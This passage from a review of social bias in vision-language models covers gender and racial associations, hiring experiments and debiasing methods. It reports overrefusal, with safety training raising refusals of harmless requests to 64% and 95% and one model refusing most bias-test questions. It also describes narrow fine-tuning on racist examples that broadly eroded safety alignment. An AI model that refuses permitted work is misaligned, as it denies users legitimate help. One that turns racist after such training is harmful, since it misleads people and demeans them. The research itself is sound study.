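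Studies of text-only models also suggest that much of the pattern forms early in training. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) located the units most involved in biased answers in Olmo 3, an open language model, at eight points during its later training. The distribution of these units across layers barely changed, although their effects could still have changed. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that instruction tuning made answers more expert overall but left demographic groups in roughly the same order.

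### Whether the encoder is the source

Marin-Llobet and colleagues conclude that the gender associations originate in the vision encoder. Their main evidence is a test in which they gave Qwen2-VL occupation names without pictures. For "nurse", "florist" and "librarian", the female signal grew towards the last layer, whereas with pictures it fell.

This does not isolate the encoder, because both measurements come from inside the language model. The encoder might represent only the scrubs in a picture, and the language model might be what associates scrubs with women. The two conditions also differ because the model prepares to predict the next word when it processes "nurse", and that word could well be "she", but it does not do this when it processes an image patch.

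A colour experiment has the same limitation. A pink hat roughly halved the male signal for construction workers, and pink scrubs more than doubled the female signal for nurses compared with blue ones. The encoder must have passed on the colour, but either the encoder or the language model could have linked pink with women. Scoring the encoder's own output, or attaching different encoders to the same language model, would better test which one did.

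The late fall in the female signal is also an unlikely cause of the "male" guesses. Each layer of a language model uses the visual tokens' values from the previous layer, so their values after the last layer never affect the answer. Adding the female direction in late layers did not change the guesses either, although the added vector was small relative to the values in those layers.

A separate male default would explain the results better. The model could associate a florist's shop with women and still answer "male" whenever the image doesn't show the person's gender. When Qwen2-VL had to explain one of its guesses, it wrote that flower shops are typically associated with women but that the job is not gender-specific, and chose "male".

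*From Individuals to Interactions* (2025), a study of gender bias in how VLMs write about relationships, offers some independent support. On one of its measures, every model favoured men when given a blank picture. Four of them, including GPT-4o, favoured women when given a real picture or no picture. A blank picture contains no gender cues, so the shift towards men cannot come from an association with anything visible.

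Most users never force a VLM to guess someone's gender. Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe the forced choice as a probe, "not a deployment scenario", and worry more about search and ranking systems that reuse a VLM's internal vectors. In a preliminary test of such a system, 70–80% of the closest matches for gender-ambiguous pictures of florists and preschool teachers were pictures of women. However, the reference pictures showed women in indoor service jobs and men in outdoor physical jobs, so the system may have matched the setting rather than the person's gender. An agent could still face a forced choice in ordinary use, such as when filling in a form with a required gender field.

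### Biased wording and biased decisions

Most studies of how alignment training affects decisions use text-only models. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and aligned versions of Meta's Llama 3 70B on an explicit and an implicit test. In the explicit test, the model had to say whether it agreed that black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". In the implicit test, it had to pair the words itself.

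Agreement with the stereotype fell from 49.6% in the base version to 8.1% in the aligned one, but the share of stereotypical pairings in the implicit test rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. An unbiased model would score about 50%. Sun and colleagues found that the aligned model processed "black" in this test mainly as a colour, and suggest that this kept its learned safeguards from activating. When they made a smaller aligned model represent the words as races, stereotypical pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%.

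Their explanation also weakens the claim that racial bias increased. If the model reads "black" as a colour, pairing it with a revolver does not necessarily show bias against Black people. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the colours, the aligned model made the stereotypical pairing only 38.5% of the time, which is below chance.

In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) applied three kinds of preference training to Llama 3 8B and measured which traits it associated with speakers who said the same thing in African American English or Standard American English. The base model linked very good and very bad traits with African American English and neutral traits with the standard dialect. None of the three methods changed this pattern much, while associations with explicit racial labels changed more easily. The preference data concerned general helpfulness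 and harmlessness, so training on examples about dialect might work better. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) cites another study in which extra preference training reduced explicit but not implicit bias.

Hiring is closer to what an agent might do. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*, gave 29 language models written candidate profiles for 177 occupations, with gender, race and disability stated. The instruction-tuned models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others.

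In ten pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the advantages for women and Black candidates were about five times as large after tuning, and the penalty for disability was 2.5 times as large. But the base models' choices hardly depended on qualifications, and tuning made the weight on qualifications 3.4 to 4.5 times as large, a bigger increase than for the disability penalty. Some of the increase in demographic effects may therefore come from the models responding more to everything in a profile.

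Preference for women and Black candidates is the opposite of what many stereotypes would predict, so alignment training may have overcorrected. Wang and colleagues examined the safety part of Olmo 3's alignment data and found that material advocating equality for disabled people was 34% less common than material advocating gender equality and 40% less common than material advocating racial equality. This could explain why disabled candidates did not gain a similar advantage, but a comparison of three groups is weak evidence for a cause.

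Instructions in the prompt may not correct bias in hiring decisions either. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) cites an experiment in which simple anti-bias prompts stopped working once the researchers added realistic details about the job. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, again in favour of Black and female candidates.

*Unveiling the "Fairness Seesaw"* (Lan, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) asked VLMs questions such as which gender does a better job in a given occupation, with "both" among the options. The models often gave the fair answer while assigning very different probabilities to men and women. This could matter if a program ranks people by those probabilities instead of using the answer. Adjusting the models' internal vectors made their answers fairer without further training.

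Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding*, likewise reduced bias without retraining. Their method shifts a picture's vectors towards other social groups and combines the resulting word predictions. In one test of occupations, it lowered gender bias by 61% on average. They also caution that bias in a model's internal vectors does not always match bias in its output, which is a reason to test decisions directly.

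Safety training can change some actions as well as answers. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studied models that can point at part of an image, which a user could misuse by asking the model to point at the criminal in a group photo. Fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-8B on refusals made it refuse harmful requests more often, both for pointing and for answers in words. Refusals in words increased even when the training data contained only refusals to point.

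More refusals can make a model less useful. The same study cites two earlier kinds of safety training that raised a related model's refusals of harmless requests from 21% to 64% in one case and 95% in the other. Refusing also doesn't help when the task is legitimate, such as ranking job applicants, and only the reason for the ranking is unfair.

### Identity shown in a photo

The hiring experiments stated each candidate's identity in words, but an agent may see it in a photo. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Hirota, Boone and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a photo influences answers when the request has nothing to do with the person shown. This avoids the refusals that older tests can trigger by asking about the person directly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 81–100% of the questions on four of those older tests.

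The researchers asked 20 VLMs for stories about an imaginary person, attaching a face photo to each request as the user's own. None of the models treated all users alike. Mechanics appeared more often in stories for men, and nurses in stories for women. The study's bias score measures how unevenly such details are distributed between groups, on a scale from 0 to 100. The gender score was 14.5 for GPT-5 and as high as 48.0 among the open models. Chance differences between samples of stories can raise the score even for an unbiased model, so these figures probably overstate the bias somewhat.

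When the task was a multiple-choice exam, all the scores were below 4. An agent with a narrow task may therefore show less of this bias than one that writes freely.

Safety training alone did not explain which models did better. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, whose developers report such training, scored 42.7 for gender in the stories, worse than the 21.4 for LLaVA-OneVision, whose developers report none. Hirota and colleagues suggest that continuous monitoring after release may help explain the lower scores of closed models, but the developers of those models disclose too little to test this.

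Two other studies compared a model's behaviour with and without pictures, and their results suggest that a photo can change the direction of a bias:

- *VIGNETTE* (2025) compared Llama 3.2's decisions about people with and without pictures. With pictures, it chose British, Scottish and Hispanic people more often and Chinese, Thai, Vietnamese and Pakistani people less often. The study attributes this to the vision encoder, but a picture also shows nationality less clearly than a word does.
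- Barnhart and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 Vision linked very good and very bad traits with African American English when it received only text. When it received photos of Black and white people, it linked the same traits with white people.

A text-only audit may therefore miss or mismeasure the bias of an agent that sees faces. Neither comparison shows what alignment training contributes, because neither tested the same VLM before and after that training. Repeating the hiring experiment with matched base and aligned VLMs, once with photos and once with written descriptions, would measure that contribution.

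### How later training can undo alignment

Developers often adapt a finished VLM to a particular job by fine-tuning it on a small set of examples. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) tested the effect of harmful examples by fine-tuning the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on face photos paired with racist answers. They used 1,500 examples from a set of about 1,800.

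The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model ordinary questions about everyday photos that had nothing to do with race. Another AI model rated the answers from 0 to 100 for how harmful or otherwise misaligned they were, and the researchers kept the worst of three answers to each question. The average score rose from 1.4 before fine-tuning to 70.7 afterwards. On questions without images, it reached only 41.2.

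The gap was wider when the researchers trained fewer parameters. The score was 39.1 with images and 1.2 without them, so a text-only safety test would have found almost nothing wrong. But the two tests used different questions, and all the harmful training examples included a photo. Asking the same questions with and without images would show whether the images made the difference.

Gulati and Raval also report that a training set with only 10% harmful examples raised the score to 39.12 ± 1.51. They give the same score and margin for the run with fewer parameters, which used only harmful examples. One of the two figures may be a copying error, so the 10% result needs confirmation.

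The racist answers could have taught the model new stereotypes, so the experiment does not show that old ones from web captions resurfaced. It also does not show where the damage occurred, because the fine-tuning changed both the vision encoder and the language model.

Attempts to repair the model only partly worked. Further training on about 2,000 harmless examples from an unrelated domain lowered the score from 70.7 to 40.8. Subtracting the average difference between the harmful and the original model's internal vectors lowered it to 50.4 at best, and at one layer a stronger correction raised the score back to 69.1.

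## Changing the encoder or its training data

Developers who aren't limited to training the language model can change the vision encoder's behavior in three ways. They can alter the image-caption pairs it learns from, update its weights while training the language model, or correct its output.

### Rebalancing the training pairs

Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, trained more than 150 models to test whether balanced data produces a less biased encoder. They distinguish two kinds of bias. Representation bias is a preference for one group when the image gives no evidence either way, such as scoring "man" above "woman" for a photo of an empty street. Association bias is a difference in how strongly the model links each group with something, such as an occupation.

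Their method, M4, labels the perceived gender and the occupation in every image and caption. It then gives each pair a weight $q$ between 0 and 1, which is the probability of keeping it. If every image showed one man or one woman, the weights would have to satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[q\,(s-\pi)]\approx 0\quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}[q\,(s-\pi)\,y]\approx 0$$

where $s$ is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, $\pi$ is the target share of women, and $y$ is 1 if the pair involves a given occupation. The first condition balances the whole dataset and the second balances the occupation.

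Suppose a dataset has 600 men, 90 of them pilots, and 400 women, 10 of them pilots. With a target of one half, one solution is to keep all the women, 10 of the male pilots and 390 of the other men. "Pilot" then occurs equally often with men and women, so the ideal contrastive score is the same for both. But only 20 of the 100 pilots remain, so the encoder has fewer examples of pilots to learn from. On the real data, M4 removed about 10% of the pairs.

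An encoder could still link pilots with men indirectly, because cockpits look like machines and other captions may link machines with men. The researchers therefore made a second version of the data that also balanced related words such as "computer" and "briefcase". This reduced representation bias further, but association bias was worse than with simple balancing, probably because M4 could not satisfy all the conditions at once.

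Representation bias depended mostly on the data the model saw last, even when that data made up only the final 10% of training. Association bias changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, whether that data came first or last. A short round of extra training on balanced data can therefore correct a male default, but it does much less to weaken the link between men and pilots.

Balancing made the CLIP models better at classifying images and worse at matching images with captions. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues traced both effects to the removal of pictures of people, who are rare in ImageNet but appear in over 40% of COCO.

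The loss of accuracy disappeared when they trained SigLIP on better-filtered pairs, and ImageNet accuracy rose slightly, from 77.0% to 77.5%. To measure association bias, they had the model choose which of two photos, one of a man and one of a woman, showed a person with a given occupation. The largest gap for any occupation fell from 38.8 to 29.9 percentage points on FairFace. For the occupation with the largest gap, the model still picked one gender about 65% of the time, compared with 69% before. On a set of more ordinary photos, the largest gap fell from 28.4 to 20.5 points.

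Google applied the same filtering techniques to the training data of SigLIP 2. *SigLIP 2* reports a representation bias of 7.3% for a large model, compared with 35.5% for the original SigLIP of the same size. The training losses and the mix of languages also changed, so filtering may not explain the whole drop. In a multilingual audit, Al Sahili and colleagues found that SigLIP 2 still showed crime stereotypes in English. Balancing covers only the groups and words that developers list, so an encoder can still learn other associations.

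### Captions that include more

Rebalancing chooses among existing captions, so it can do little for details that hardly any caption mentions. Richer captions address this directly, because representing a detail reduces the encoder's training loss more when more captions mention it.

People write down counts, positions and events when the instructions ask for them, but paying them to caption billions of images would be expensive, so developers mostly have VLMs write the captions. *RICO* (2025) credits OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 with popularising the practice in 2023, after which others applied it to VLMs and CLIP-style encoders. Some systems write a new caption from the image alone, while CapsFusion merges a machine caption with the original alt-text. Merging can keep a name or place that the image does not show, but it may also keep the seller's wording. *RICO* argues that current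 methods still lose considerable information because they don't check that the caption covers the image.

Machine captions also have their own recognisable styles. *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026) describes a text classifier trained to identify which of several models wrote a caption, using 30,000 captions from each model. It was right 99.70% of the time. A recognisable style isn't necessarily harmful, and many of the differences, including those in detail and colour, did not reliably appear in images generated from the captions. But a dataset captioned by one model would repeat that model's choices about what to mention throughout its captions, whereas web captions at least come from many writers.

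Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence of harm in *From Descriptive Richness to Bias*. They compared standard short captions with longer ones enriched by language models. The enriched captions contained more gender bias and mentioned more objects that were not in the image. Models trained on them amplified gender bias by 30.9% on average and increased mentions of absent objects by 59.5%. A longer caption gives its writer more chances to guess, which may explain both results. They did not test alt-text, so machine captions could still be less biased than the web captions they replace.

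*TextTeacher* (2026), which presents a way to train vision models using captions, warns that a captioning model could pass bias from its web data through its captions into visual features, where it might be hard to detect. The paper does not measure this effect. Dropping captions might not solve the problem, since encoders trained on images alone have shown some of the same stereotypes.

### Training the encoder through the language model

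When the encoder is not frozen, mistakes in the language model's answers can change it. With $z$ for the encoder's output and $v$ for the visual tokens, the gradient that tells training how to adjust the encoder's parameters $\phi$ to lower the loss $L$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \phi}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial v}\,\frac{\partial v}{\partial z}\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial \phi}$$

The first factor is calculated by working backwards through the language model and describes how changing each visual token would change the loss. The second carries this through the connector, and the third converts it into changes to the encoder's weights. If a training question asks whether a kettle's cord is frayed, the encoder can lower the loss by producing different tokens for frayed and intact cords. Captions that never mention cords don't train it to make this distinction. Training can also bias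 the encoder in the same way. If the preferred answers in the training data favour people in suits, the encoder may learn to make suits more prominent in its tokens.

Song, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, compared two ways of training a whole VLM after it had learned to answer visual questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of a good answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which the paper counts as a form of reinforcement learning (RL), also uses a worse answer to the same question:

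$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^{c})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{c})}-\log\frac{\pi(y^{r})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{r})}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi(y^c)$ and $\pi(y^r)$ are the model's probabilities for the chosen and rejected answers, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage, $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference, and $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

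In one example, both answers mention a window's curtains, but one describes them as floral and the other as white. To prefer the right answer, the model has to detect the floral pattern. Song and colleagues suggest that such contrasts explain why DPO's gradients concentrated on the relevant part of the image, while SFT's were more scattered.

They then tested the encoders without the language models. Among encoders trained with a 3-billion-parameter language model, the one trained by DPO scored 1.83 points higher on ImageNet than the one trained by SFT. GRPO, another reinforcement learning method, gave a similar advantage of 1.93 points in a separate model. The comparison slightly favours DPO because SFT doesn't train on the rejected answers.

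PIVOT uses this to improve an existing encoder. The researchers attached each encoder to a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, trained both on 3 million instruction examples and then applied DPO with 20,000 preference pairs. They then detached the encoder, froze it and built a new VLM around it. The table shows the new VLMs' average scores on 16 visual question benchmarks.

| Encoder | Original | Trained with SFT | Trained with PIVOT |
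|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, 400M | 50.9 | 52.2 | 53.2 |
| SigLIP 2, 400M | 52.4 | 54.6 | 55.6 |
| SigLIP 2, 1B | 53.9 | 55.4 | 56.7 |

More than half of each gain came from training the encoder with a language model at all, and DPO added another 1.0 to 1.3 points. PIVOT also improved CLIP by 3.2 points and DINOv2 by 2.7 points.

The extra training took 18 hours on eight H100 graphics processors. According to the paper, this is less than 1% of the computation for standard vision pretraining. The method requires an encoder that has already been fully pretrained, but many developers who could never train SigLIP 2 from scratch could afford to update an existing encoder this way.

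PIVOT's main experiments measured performance on visual question answering, object recognition and segmentation (labelling the parts of an image), but not social bias. PIVOT could therefore weaken a stereotype, strengthen it or leave it unchanged. Repeating the experiments with preference pairs that differ only in whether the answer relies on a stereotype would show whether PIVOT can correct stereotyped associations as well as improve accuracy.

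### Encoders that take instructions

An ordinary encoder processes a photo without using the question asked about it. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (Mao, Lin and Chu, 2026) presents an encoder called LIVE that receives the question together with the image. SigLIP's frozen text encoder turns the question into a vector, and one added layer passes that vector into the vision encoder. Training pulls the resulting image vector towards the vector of the correct answer.

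The researchers had Gemini 2.0 Flash write roughly 16.4 million questions and answers about ImageNet photos because captions alone would not supply enough questions. Some of the questions are about details that captions usually leave out, such as whether there is coffee in a mug or which of two mugs is on the left.

LIVE scored 76.3% on a test built from image pairs that CLIP confuses, compared with 37.0% for the SigLIP encoder it started from. A smaller LIVE model scored 71.2% on GQA, a test of questions about objects and their relations, while LLaVA scored 63.3%.

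When the researchers replaced the specific questions with "caption the image", accuracy fell from 67.4% to 13.1% on GQA, but only from 69.5% to 65.1% on the confusing pairs. Most of the improvement on the confusing pairs therefore probably came from the detailed answers used in training, which suggests that richer text could help ordinary encoders too.

LIVE has to process the image again for every new question, which would add noticeable computation for an agent that asks many. The study selected answers by similarity and did not connect LIVE to a language model, so its value to an agent can only be inferred. The study also did not test for social bias. An encoder that looks for whatever the user names could find a frayed cord, but it could also find signs of someone's religion. Mao and colleagues acknowledge the risk of targeted profiling.

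### Removing attention heads

A more selective approach than retraining the whole encoder is to find the parts that carry an association and switch them off. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a ViT-L/14 model trained on LAION-2B. The model's final image vector is a sum of contributions, including one from each of its 384 attention heads.

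1. For each head and occupation, the researchers averaged the head's contribution over all the photos of people in that occupation.
2. They compared this average with text vectors for the occupation and for gender or age groups, and flagged heads that pointed clearly towards one group.
3. They replaced each flagged head's contribution with its average over all photos, so that it no longer varied with the person shown.

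They tested the result on 25,416 photos of people in 42 occupations. They measured bias with Cramér's $V$, which is 0 if the predicted occupation is unrelated to gender and 1 if the relation is as strong as possible. Removing four gender heads lowered $V$ from 0.381 to 0.362 and raised accuracy from 64.3% to 64.7%. Removing four random heads from the same layers left $V$ at 0.381.

The effect was much larger for doctors:

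| Doctors | Women labelled doctor | Women labelled nurse | Men labelled doctor | Men labelled nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 13.4% | 78.2% | 37.2% | 39.4% |
| After | 29.6% | 55.3% | 38.3% | 36.7% |

A single head in the last layer accounted for 87% of the reduction in bias for doctors. But accuracy on nurses fell by 5.4 points, because the model labelled more nurses as doctors.

Age was harder to isolate. Removing three heads changed $V$ only from 0.224 to 0.222. The model still recognised only 44.8% of older guards, compared with about 90% of young ones, though there were just 29 older guards. Age may depend on many heads, or the method may be poor at finding the right ones.

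The researchers chose their cut-offs for flagging heads by finding the lowest $V$ on the same photos. The random heads had no such advantage, so the overall improvement of 5% may be somewhat overstated. Yasser and colleagues describe removing heads as a diagnosis, not a remedy, since it can shift errors from one group to another. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025), an earlier study that corrects attention heads, points out that someone could reverse its method to strengthen a bias.

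### Correcting the encoder's output

Other methods leave the encoder as it is and edit its vectors. Setting individual numbers in a vector to a neutral value is simple but often incomplete. Suppose photos of women have the vector (1, 1) and photos of men (−1, −1). Setting the first number to zero leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which a language model could still tell apart. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) instead removes every direction from which a simple classifier can read gender, and puts back a neutral average:

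$$z'=z-BB^{\top}(z-\bar z)$$

The columns of $B$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span those directions, and $\bar z$ is the neutral average. In the example, $B$ would be the diagonal and both photos would end up with the same vector. The paper reports an average improvement of 18.5% across four fairness measures with little loss of accuracy. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) uses a similar projection to stop VLMs from reporting absent objects, removing the directions most associated with training captions.

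Sparse autoencoders offer finer control because researchers can switch off single features. *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) combines them with projection and reports the best results so far among methods that need no retraining. In addition to their LLaVA experiments, An and colleagues tested how using more of the edited vector and less of the original affects CLIP's accuracy on ten ImageNet categories that are easy to tell apart.

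| Share of edited vector | Gender MaxSkew | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.188 | 99.5% |
| 40% | 0.162 | 99.0% |
| 60% | 0.142 | 97.5% |
| 80% | 0.117 | 88.6% |
| 100% | 0.106 | 59.1% |

A partial correction is the sensible choice because it achieves most of the gain without the heavy losses. Correcting one attribute can also worsen another. At full strength, switching off the age features instead of random ones reduced age skew from 0.901 to 0.727 but raised racial skew from 0.576 to 0.630.

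Many earlier methods edit only the text vectors. *Data Matters Most* tested three of them, including Bias Prompts, which removes gender and race directions from caption vectors. In the large OpenCLIP model trained on 400 million image-text pairs, Bias Prompts cut gender skew in crime labels on FairFace from 2.18 to 0.12, but racial skew rose from 2.76 to 4.31, and the share of portraits given a crime label rose from 3% to 9%. These methods may help image search, but they don't help a VLM that discards the text encoder.

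Editing only one side can also damage the match between images and text. *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* attributes the loss of accuracy in earlier methods to this imbalance and corrects both sides together. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) has the same aim but uses a direct formula instead of training. But correcting both sides is not always better. When An and colleagues applied their edits to both the image and text encoders independently, the result usually fell between the results of editing each encoder alone.

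A VLM can also fail when its input changes in a way it did not learn to handle. In their tests of ViD, Zhao and colleagues applied several older debiasing methods to complete VLMs and asked yes-or-no questions about which objects were in a photo. With one method, accuracy was 50.16%, no better than guessing. The F1 score, which rewards finding the objects that are present, was 4.35 out of 100, so the model must have missed nearly all of them. Incompatible output formats caused some of these failures, but a low bias score is still of little use when the model can no longer answer the questions.

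### Missing features and necessary ones

The data processing inequality also applies to edited vectors, so no edit to the output can add a feature that the encoder left out. If the encoder kept faint signs of fraying, an edit could make them easier for the language model to use. Switching off an attention head does not help either, since it only removes that head's contribution. The encoder has to learn the feature from captions, questions or other training that depends on it, and the images have to show it clearly enough.

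Removing too much is also a risk. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues point out that an encoder that could not detect gender could not tell whether "father" or "mother" fits a photo. An agent that describes family photos to a blind user needs to make that distinction, and one that assesses a rash may need to take skin tone into account. Their balanced models showed no significant loss in recognising men and women, as one would expect from a method that removes the association between gender and occupation but keeps the information about gender.

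The language model can still apply its own stereotypes to any remaining gender information, including clues from clothing, hairstyle or background. In image search, SANER, another method tested in *Data Matters Most*, neutralises a query such as "a doctor" but leaves "a female doctor" unchanged. An agent could similarly correct image vectors when it ranks job applicants and leave them uncorrected when a user asks who is in a photo. Retraining the encoder does not allow this choice, because the new weights apply to every task.
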